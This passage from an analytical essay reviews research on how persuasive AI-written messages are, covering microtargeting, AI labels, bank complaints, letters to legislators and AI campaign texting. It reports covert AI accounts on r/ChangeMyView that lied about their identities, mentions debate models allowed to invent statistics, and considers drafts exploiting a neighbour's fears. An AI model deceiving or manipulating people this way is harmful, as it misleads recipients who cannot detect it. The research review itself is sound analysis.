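Most of the human writers in the earlier studies were amateurs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models from four companies with expert human persuaders. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, tested persuasion on 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

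The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was more persuasive than all four groups, beating the ordinary public by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9, the tournament's top performers by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

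The researchers then gave 43 of the defeated debaters a training tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written instead. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the 1.0-point rise in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

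Limiting the AI made more difference. In one condition the researchers held its replies to about the length and speed of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | – |

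(The first gap is larger than the 4.6 points above because it uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment.)

With the limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, while the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. Participants were poor at noticing falsehood, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had lied (r = 0.05).

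Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver, which fits *Levers* well. But they restricted length and speed together, so the experiment can't show whether a long message sent slowly would keep the advantage. For letters and emails, that would be more useful to know.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to the AI, and others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

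Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The immediate effect can still affect a petition or a ballot, because a signature or vote counts even after the opinion behind it has faded.

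### When the user pastes in each reply

A user can also ask the assistant to draft follow-up messages. Suppose the neighbour texts back that the closure would be a nuisance. The user pastes the text into the assistant, asks for a reply, sends it, and does the same with the next answer. The assistant receives a series of drafting requests from one person, but the neighbour is now unknowingly in a conversation with the assistant.

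No experiment here tested a user sending AI-written messages to a neighbour. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that none of their human persuaders could use AI text. Still, their results suggest that if the user forwards full drafts, the neighbour gets something like the unrestricted AI, with a delay of perhaps half a minute. If the user asks the AI for replies of normal text-message length, the neighbour gets something like the restricted version, which did as well as coached debating champions. Those debaters moved people by 9.7 points, while ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7. On these figures, an unskilled user could roughly double their effect without sending any message that looked unusual.

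Relaying also removes some of a single letter's safeguards. The assistant no longer depends on the user's description of the neighbour, because it can read the neighbour's objections and answer them. The user also has less time to check each message. A user can feasibly check three claims in a letter before delivering it, but hardly anyone will check three dozen during an exchange of texts.

The effect may be smaller in practice. The participants were paid volunteers who typically stayed for 14 minutes, while a neighbour may well stop answering after the second 300-word message. The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers. People who know each other already have some influence over one another, and the AI may add less to that than it did between strangers. It could also add more, if the neighbour trusts a friend's words more than a machine's, and we can't tell from the experiments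 which is true.

### Telling readers that AI wrote the text

One proposed protection is to label AI-written text, and some laws now require this in certain cases. Early evidence suggested that readers would rate such text lower. In *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing Ways About Politics, But Humans Dislike AI Authors* (2023), Palmer and Spirling asked people to judge arguments written by a language model and by crowd workers. The model's arguments did at least as well as the human ones, but judges who knew which were which preferred the human arguments. Karinshak and colleagues similarly found that readers liked GPT-3's vaccination messages, but liked messages less when they were labeled as AI-written.

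Both studies measured what readers thought of a text, whereas Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labelling its author changed how much it persuaded them. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author. Over 90% of the people who saw a label believed it. Messages with the AI label moved readers 1.0 point less than those with the human label and 0.1 points more than those with no label. Neither difference was significant, and the label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The one exception was that older readers reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

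The result is fairly solid for the case it covers, but the confidence interval for the AI label against no label runs from −1.7 to 2.0 points, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have restored some of the trust that readers lost on seeing the word "AI". Also, 31% of the people who saw no label already believed that AI had written the message, so a label adds less information. In late 2022, by contrast, about 94% of the people who read an AI message in one of Bai and colleagues' experiments thought a human had written it.

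Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people who dislike AI authors may still be moved by them because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can find credible whoever wrote them. If so, an AI label might do more to weaken a message that depends on the sender's sincerity, such as a personal story or an appeal to friendship. An AI-written letter from a neighbour could easily depend on sincerity, but nobody in these studies received a message from someone they knew.

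A warning can give readers more information than a label. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short text explaining that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that people can instruct them to persuade. A more specific version also told readers which side the AI was instructed to argue for. According to the title, the approach gave some protection.

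The effect of such a warning on the recipient of a letter is less clear. Someone who asks a chatbot about a policy may assume the answer is neutral, so a warning that the chatbot was instructed to argue one side gives them new information. The neighbour already knows the letter's purpose, so a label would add only that AI wrote it, and that information made almost no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

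## Whether tailoring a message to its reader adds to the effect

Most of the messages in those experiments were the same for every reader, and Hölbling and colleagues note that this is true of most studies of AI persuasion. An assistant could instead write a different letter for each house on the street, perhaps about road safety for a family with small children and about noise for a nurse who works nights. The evidence that such tailoring makes AI persuasion especially dangerous is weaker than many people think. Studies that do vary personal data mostly find that a tailored message changes opinions little more than a good generic one, and a badly tailored message often does worse.

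### How microtargeting works

Microtargeting is tailoring done to many people or groups from data about them. A campaign usually takes four steps:

1. It collects data about people, such as their age, party or social media posts.
2. It infers traits that it can't observe directly, such as personality.
3. It writes a version of the message for each trait or group, or chooses one from a stock of existing ads.
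4. It delivers each version to the right people and, if it can, measures their response to improve the next round.

The second step was already possible before language models. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite earlier work in which software used 300 Facebook likes to judge people's personalities more accurately than their spouses did. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that language models can do something similar with ordinary text.

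The third step has become much cheaper. Simchon and colleagues used a short prompt to have GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite political ads for two personality types, then used another model to check that each version suited its type. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) put the cost of a three-round debate tailored to one person at less than half a US cent.

Language models help less with the fourth step. David Rand, who studies political persuasion at MIT, told MIT News in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023) that a platform selling goods can see who bought them, while a campaign rarely gets reliable information on voters' attitudes or decisions. But the user with the petition knows the neighbour, can put the letter through the door and will find out whether the neighbour signs.

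Targeting can also mean choosing who receives a message without changing its wording. According to its title, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* is about harm from this kind of targeting. It isn't evidence of whether tailoring a message's wording to its reader makes it more persuasive.

### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose half the households on a street have young children, and a campaigner has two letters. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points each letter adds to a household's support for the closure.

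| Letter | Households with children | Other households | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Noise | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The campaigner sends the safety letter to households with children and the noise letter to the rest, which raises support by 6.5 points on average. How impressive this is depends on the comparison:

- Compared with no message, the gain is 6.5 points. This is the whole effect of the letters, and most of it has nothing to do with tailoring.
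- Compared with a generic letter, the gain is smaller. If the campaigner would otherwise have picked one of the two letters at random for everyone, support would have risen by 5.5 points on average, so tailoring adds 1 point.
- Compared with the single best letter for everyone, the safety letter, tailoring adds only 0.5 points.

Only the last two comparisons measure what tailoring adds, and the last is the hardest to pass. If e(m, g) is the effect of message m on group g, the gain over the single best message is

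average over g of [max over m of e(m, g)] − max over m of [average over g of e(m, g)].

Tailoring a message to its reader adds nothing if the same message works best on every group, which may be common in politics. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that persuasive messages move people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways.

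The formula also assumes that the sender knows the effects. A campaigner who guesses wrongly and swaps the letters raises support by only 4.5 points, less than either letter would have alone. Some studies compare matched messages with mismatched ones. In the example, that comparison gives a difference of 2 points, four times the gain over the single best letter, because it adds the harm of a bad fit to the benefit of a good one.

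*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a consensus that personalisation plays a decisive role, but the first comparison isn't evidence for tailoring. Every persuasive text in the experiment is tailored, and only the neutral control text is not. The experiment can therefore compare one model with another, but it can't show whether generic texts would have worked just as well.

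### Tested messages and guessed ones

The best evidence in favour of targeting comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg, Rand and colleagues. According to MIT News, they showed video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, recorded which ads persuaded whom, and trained a machine-learning model on the results. More than 5,000 new participants then saw an ad chosen by that model, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or only basic information about the policy.

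Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad moved people by 3 points, targeting would have moved them by up to about 5. Targeting on more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The advantage of targeting differed substantially between the two policies.

In a second experiment, the campaign could also choose which issue to raise with each person. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the study's conclusion that this was no more effective than showing everyone the same well-tested ad, though it clearly beat sending ads with no testing or targeting.

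Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether a language model could get a similar advantage without trial data. In July 2023, 8,587 US participants gave up to ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues for each participant assigned to receive one. Some messages used between one and nine of the person's real attributes, some used false attributes, and the rest used no personal data.

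| Message | Average effect compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to real attributes | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to false attributes | 3.12 points |

The difference between the tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.23). On two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse, and on the other two there was no clear difference. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which was not significant either. Readers of the tailored version were 3 percentage points more likely to think AI had written it, so tailoring may have made the messages look more artificial.

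The generic message that Hackenburg and Margetts call the "best message" was what GPT-4 wrote when it knew nothing about the reader, and nobody had tested it against alternatives. It was therefore an easier baseline to beat than the one Tappin and colleagues used, so the choice of baseline can't explain why tailoring succeeded in Tappin and colleagues' study but failed in Hackenburg and Margetts's.

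A more likely explanation is that the data differed. Tappin and colleagues knew from thousands of people's reactions which ad worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what a list of attributes implied. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have misjudged what members of a group believe, or put them off by stereotyping them. Human campaigners may misjudge their audience too. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

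Argyle and colleagues found that AI-written messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points in two experiments, but microtargeted messages did not clearly do better than a single generic one. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found gains from giving a model information about the person it was trying to persuade, but these were small compared with the gains from larger models and post-training.

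Language models may still be able to tailor messages well despite these results. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only GPT-4, which is now an old model, and used one style of prompt. When Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They regard their estimate as a lower bound.

### When the outcome is a rating

Studies that match messages to personality tend to report more success, but many of them measure how persuasive readers say a message is, rather than whether it changed their minds.

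Simchon and colleagues studied openness to experience, the trait that separates people who seek novelty from those who prefer the familiar. In two studies, with 440 and 804 UK participants, people rated ten real Facebook ads from 1 to 5. The closer an ad's style was to a person's own level of openness, the more persuasive they found it. The effect was less than half as large with ads rewritten by ChatGPT (a coefficient of −0.03 per unit of mismatch, compared with −0.07 and −0.08 for the real ads). With GPT-3's ads, it was just short of statistical significance.

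The researchers acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that they matter at scale. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match brought 2,490 more people in every 100,000 over the midpoint of the rating scale. They compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones, not with a generic ad for everyone, so some of that difference may come from the poor fit of the mismatched ads.

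Matz and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT messages matched to readers' psychological profiles with messages that were not personalised. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that the matched messages did better across four studies. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) lists this work among studies in which readers rated tailored content as more persuasive. The work therefore passes the second comparison, but only for ratings, which don't show whether readers changed their minds.

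Simchon and colleagues defend using ratings of persuasiveness by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at r = 0.41. That relationship is real but loose, and the two measures can even give opposite results. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The model played an introvert or an extrovert and argued for or against the motion. People rated it as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their own opinion more when it disagreed with them. Matching its personality to theirs had no detectable effect on either measure.

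In this experiment, the researchers matched the speaker's personality to the participant's, which is a different task from choosing arguments to suit a reader. The experiment is still a good reason to treat ratings with caution. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews similar findings, likewise treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

Ratings by outsiders are even weaker evidence. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, had a language model answer toxic Reddit comments and asked nearly 4,800 people how likely each answer was to persuade the commenter to be more civil. Two versions matched or beat the generic reply. One gave the model the preceding messages in the thread, and the other added ten of the commenter's earlier posts. Four other versions, which all involved retraining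 the model on other replies, did worse.

The retraining seems to have caused the failures. When the retrained model saw both the thread and the commenter's history, 91% of its replies made no attempt to moderate the discussion. The original model never had this problem when given the same information. But nobody asked the commenters themselves, and a field experiment that Cima and colleagues describe gives some reason to doubt that tailoring helps. In that experiment, replies adapted to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts.

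### The cost of a bad match

Caffier and colleagues measured behaviour as well as ratings. Participants saw six short social media posts from cancer charities and could give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 and human writers each wrote generic posts and posts tailored to 24 groups, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Every participant saw two generic posts, two written for their own group and two written for a group unlike their own. In each pair, a human wrote one post and GPT-4.5 wrote the other.

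In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less than either. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. The gain was statistically significant but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent.

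It also isn't clear that the AI was responsible for the gain. The figures combine human and AI writers, and the AI's posts were the same in both studies, while the human writers changed. In the second study, they were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves, with a prize for the most successful posts. The human writers may explain the gain, but this is a guess, because the data showed no significant difference between human and AI writers in how much tailoring helped. However, readers rated the AI's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55.

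For the AI's posts, a bad match lowered the rating by about 0.4 points and a good match did not raise it. Hackenburg and Margetts found a similar pattern: messages tailored to false attributes had half the effect of the generic message. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports that individually targeted messages about climate policy were not unusually persuasive either, but messages that people were predicted to dislike reduced their support for climate protection. Tailoring with poor data can therefore make a message less persuasive, and an opponent could use mismatched messages to put people off a cause.

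### Debates with personal data

The largest figure for tailoring comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had people debate either GPT-4 or another person over several short rounds. Eder and colleagues report that GPT-4, when given facts such as a participant's age, education and political affiliation, was 81.7% more likely than a human opponent to increase the participant's agreement. This is an increase in odds, so if 30% of people moved towards a human opponent, about 44% would move towards GPT-4.

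*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* gives the figure as 81.2% and describes the baseline as a persuader without personal data. The two descriptions are compatible if that persuader was human. In that case the figure combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a person with the advantage of having the data. Without the data, GPT-4 also did better than humans, according to Timm and colleagues, though not significantly. Tailoring therefore accounts for only part of the 81.7%, and comparing GPT-4 with and without the data would isolate its effect.

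Timm and colleagues made that comparison with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. Each of their 33 participants took part in four kinds of debate and read two fixed arguments, one by a human and one by the model. Participants rated their opinion from 1 to 7 before and after each debate or argument.

| Debate | Average shift towards the model's side | Share who moved that way |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.78 | 43% |
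| With invented statistics allowed | 0.82 | 44% |
| With the person's demographics and personality | 0.48 | 34% |
| With both, and three models planning each reply | 1.15 | 51% |

With so few participants, the margin of error on each average shift is nearly half a point, so even the largest difference could be due to chance. Personal data alone showed no benefit. The researchers noticed that the model spent much of each tailored reply empathising and restating the person's view, which left less room for facts.

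The combined version did best, but it also had a private planning stage that the others lacked. Its advantage could come from the planning, from using invented statistics about things the person cared about, or from both. The experiment is far too small to show whether statistics persuade better when they suit the reader, but if they do, the tailored falsehood is a greater worry than the tailoring itself.

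Even the plain debater had read the participant's opinion in their own words and replied to their arguments. Any conversation allows some tailoring of this kind, because people reveal what matters to them as they talk, so a list of their demographics may add little. A fixed letter can't be adjusted as the reader responds, so what the user tells the assistant in advance could matter more.

### Is tailoring the main danger?

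The evidence suggests that tailoring a political message does not make it more persuasive to an average reader. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailored texts were not detectably more persuasive than generic ones. In *Levers*, prompting a model for facts and letting it hold a conversation each added a few points. Information seems considerably more important than personal data.

The case for volume, meaning the number of messages, is weaker than the case for information. Software can produce messages in bulk, and at the price Timm and colleagues give, $100 would pay for about 22,000 tailored debates. But people have to read the messages, and reaching many people doesn't guarantee much effect. Aggarwal et al. (2023) found that a large digital advertising campaign in the 2020 US presidential election raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden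 and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

Simchon and colleagues rightly say that even a small effect can decide a close election, but this is equally true of a generic message, which is easier to produce and carries no risk of being tailored wrongly. Where tailoring does work, warning people about it may not be enough. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-targeted ads and found that the ads kept their persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

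The experiments also leave out the kind of tailoring that a user with a petition could do best. They mostly tailored messages to demographics, personality scores or stated opinions. The user may know that the neighbour is lonely, owes them a favour or dreads an argument. An assistant with that information would not have to guess from a stereotype, which would remove two of the likely reasons for GPT-4's failure. It could write a letter that exploits the neighbour's fear of an argument, and we can't tell from these studies' averages how well that letter would work.

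Personal details can also make a letter better for its reader. If the user mentions that the neighbour's disabled parent visits by car, the assistant can explain whether the closure would still allow those visits, which the neighbour would surely want to know. A rule banning all personal details from the prompt would prevent both letters, but it would not stop a generic letter full of confident false claims.

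## Effects on recipients outside experiments

People in persuasion experiments have usually agreed to read whatever the researchers show them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under such enforced exposure. Outside an experiment, people can delete a text or throw away a letter without reading it. AI drafting has had a measurable effect on recipients whose job is to read what arrives, such as staff who handle a bank's complaints, but there is little sign so far of a large effect on people who are free to ignore the message.

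### Complaints to banks

Consumers can complain to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about banks, lenders and other financial firms, which must respond. When a consumer drafts a complaint with a language model, the consumer is the user and the firm's complaint handler is the recipient of the persuasive message. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024. They estimate that using a language model raises the chance of relief, such as money, a corrected record or a modified loan, by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

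An earlier version of the study, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), explains how the researchers identified AI-assisted complaints. They ran the complaints through software that detects AI-written text and counted only those it rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written. The share of such complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. Firms granted relief on 49.3% of them, compared with 39.9% of the complaints that looked clearly human-written.

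People who use AI may differ from those who don't in other ways that could explain that gap. The study therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether someone uses AI but should not otherwise affect the outcome. One was the share of a ZIP code's residents with limited English. Consumers took up AI drafting sooner where this share was high. If they then got relief more often than their other circumstances would predict, the drafting is the likely reason.

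This reasoning fails if limited English affects relief in some other way. In 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, an area's English proficiency had no significant link to relief. The same check was less reassuring for the second instrument, internet access.

They also ran experiments that changed only the style of a complaint. ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional. The 301 participants rated themselves 0.31 points more likely, on a scale from 1 to 7, to offer compensation for the edited complaints than for the originals. A further experiment with 400 people who had worked in finance gave similar results. None of these people were deciding real cases, but in a pilot study, similar participants gave higher ratings to complaints that had won money from a firm than to complaints that had won nothing.

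The better-written complaint may have influenced the handler improperly, through polish that had nothing to do with the merits, or it may have helped the handler understand a complaint that had deserved relief all along. The second seems more likely when the person complaining has limited English. Shin and colleagues found that consumers who would otherwise have done badly were more likely to use AI, and they describe it as a potential equaliser.

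By the published estimate, about 69 of every 1,000 consumers who use AI for their complaints get relief that they would not have got otherwise. If a developer protected complaint handlers by training an assistant not to try to influence them, those 69 people could lose that relief, and the benefit would go to a bank that already has professional staff to argue its side.

The advantage may not last. The CFPB received 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025 (CFPB, 2026), and most of this rise came after the period the study covers. Easier drafting may be one reason, although the totals can't establish that. Handlers who receive four times as many complaints, many of them well written, may stop treating good writing as a sign of a serious case. Consumers who write without AI could then be worse off than before.

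### Letters to legislators

Legislators' offices also read messages as part of their work. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. GPT-3, trained on those letters, wrote others, and a program alternated between human and AI emails.

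Legislators replied to the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. The AI's rate was slightly higher on education, though not significantly, and about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI's emails contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. A current model would rarely make that error.

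Kreps and Kriner use a reply only as a sign that the office found the email credible. It doesn't mean that the legislator changed their mind. The belief most at risk is the legislator's estimate of how many constituents care about an issue. Letters take effort to write, so receiving many of them has been reasonable evidence of public concern.

Automated comments had already weakened that evidence before language models. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on net neutrality in 2017, an organised campaign sent more than 8 million comments against it and one student sent 7 million in favour. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, so the manipulation was easy to detect. Campaigns can now use a language model to make every comment different. Even if every letter is honest and comes from a real constituent, a legislator can learn less from the volume about how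 much people care when each letter takes a minute to produce. An assistant can't prevent this by improving individual drafts.

### Texts and calls from campaigns

In the 2026 midterms, some US campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns load the model with approved material. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, and campaigns use it to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

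Earlier in the year, a group supporting Chris Taylor for the Wisconsin Supreme Court used such a system to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message, which Wisconsin Public Radio saw, said it came from a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Taylor won, but the result alone doesn't show whether the texts helped.

Most people who receive these texts don't answer. Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The firm said 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Those rates would produce 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges, so the firm may be counting only long exchanges as conversations.

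Other figures are similar or lower. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites the CBS report that one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Companies that sell AI texting told CMOtech that nearly 71,000 texts in another campaign had a 2% response rate and led to 115 contributions, about one for every 600 texts. Vendors have an interest in reporting good results, and their figures count replies and contributions rather than changed votes.

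The technology can help the weaker side here too. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. AI texting lets a campaign talk to far more people than its staff and volunteers could, which probably matters most to a candidate who can't hire more staff. Recipients can find the texts a nuisance. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political messages a day told NPR that she couldn't tell who was behind them.

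An experiment published in PNAS in 2026 used AI phone calls to try to change about 4,300 US adults' views on spending, either on national defence or on aid to the poor. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a male-sounding voice was no more persuasive overall than a female-sounding one. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men. The research lab's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, adds that female-sounding voices did worse when they argued against gender stereotypes.

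The phone calls were live, but a survey company had recruited the participants, who had already answered questions about both issues. The experiment therefore can't show how many strangers would answer an AI's call or stay on the line.

One covert experiment targeted people who had not consented. Researchers from Zurich had AI accounts post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), the accounts seem to have changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of real users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The people they answered didn't know they were talking to AI, but they had asked for counterarguments and were ready to read them. Strangers who get texts from a campaign haven't asked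 for its arguments and may not read them.

### From a million messages to changed minds

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a campaign sends a message to 1,000,000 people and 20% of them read it. Out of every 100 readers, 2 change their minds because of it, and 40% of those changes last until election day. The number of lasting changes is

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 1,600.

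The 2-point effect here is the share of readers who change sides, not a shift on an opinion scale. The 40% is close to the share of the effect that remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o.

Because the four numbers are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the result. They differ in how far they could realistically move.

| What changes | People reached | Share who change sides | Share of changes that last | Lasting changes |
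|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200,000 | 2% | 40% | 1,600 |
| Every change lasts | 200,000 | 2% | 100% | 4,000 |
| The message is twice as persuasive | 200,000 | 4% | 40% | 3,200 |
| Everyone reads it, as in an experiment | 1,000,000 | 2% | 40% | 8,000 |

For a given number of messages, the share of recipients who read them can vary more than any other factor. It could be 1% for an unwanted text and close to 100% in a paid experiment, a hundredfold difference. Making the persuasion last longer could multiply the overall effect by at most 2.5, and a campaign can get much of that gain by sending its messages just before the vote. A stronger model might make a message several times more persuasive, but only to people who open it.

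A live exchange is more persuasive but reaches fewer people. If 1.7% of the million recipients reply, as in the campaign that Tadepalli cites, there will be 17,000 conversations. Conversations in *Levers* had about one and a half times the effect of a single message, which would mean that 3 in every 100 people change sides instead of 2. If 40% of those changes last, the conversations produce 204 lasting changes. Even if 10 in every 100 people changed sides, there would be only 680 lasting changes.

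Another 183,000 people would read the opening text without replying. It probably persuades very few of them by itself, since an opening text is typically an introduction and a question. If it worked as well on them as the original message, they would add 1,464 lasting changes, for a total of 1,668 with the weaker conversation and 2,144 with the stronger one. A campaign might therefore do better to put its whole argument in the first message, unless that makes people less likely to read it.

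Low readership protects people from bulk messages, but gives them little protection from a message that one person sends to another. A neighbour will probably read a petition letter from someone they know, and a complaint handler has to read a complaint. Because these recipients are almost certain to see the message, the persuasiveness of the draft matters much more.

### Why large effects have not appeared

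Tadepalli argues that the persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. If the ads had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

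According to Tadepalli, foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the same study found traditional methods currently scale better. A campaign gains little from a low cost per voter if it can't find enough people willing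 to talk.

The main reply is that real-world effects are hard to measure. If the 1,600 people in the example all switched from one candidate to the other in a race with 2 million votes, the margin would change by 3,200 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. Ten such campaigns would change it by 1.6 points, still less than the polls' four-point error. An effect of that size could decide a close race without being detectable in the results. The election result is evidence against an enormous effect, but the polls would already have reflected any persuasion that happened before they were taken.

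The $187 million is also weak evidence about persuasive writing. A campaign that uses AI to produce a video ad may simply be making an ordinary ad more cheaply. OpenAI could report only the influence operations it caught, which may have been the clumsier ones.

Linch agrees that measurement is poor, and thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Experiments may understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can try. Linch also warns against reading too much into laboratory successes such as the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people gave away only fractions of a pound. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects, and places current AI between a typical person and a typical professional persuader in persuasive ability. That seems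 reasonable for mass persuasion, but less so for a message that the recipient has to read.

Another reply is that campaigns have only just started using AI. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it had reached about half of its target of more than 100. A Democratic strategist quoted in *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) expects the 2028 presidential race to be the "first AI campaign". As more campaigns use AI, they will send more messages, but more people will probably ignore them.

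Effects may also cancel out. If two rivals text the same undecided voters with equally good systems, each may win over as many people as the other, leaving the election result unchanged. This can't explain much about the 2026 ads, since one party paid for nearly all of them, but it could become important as both sides adopt AI texting. Recipients could still be harmed. If each side wins over 1,600 people with false claims, 3,200 people have been misled even though the result is the same.

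## Adding the recipient's beliefs and removing the incentive to change them

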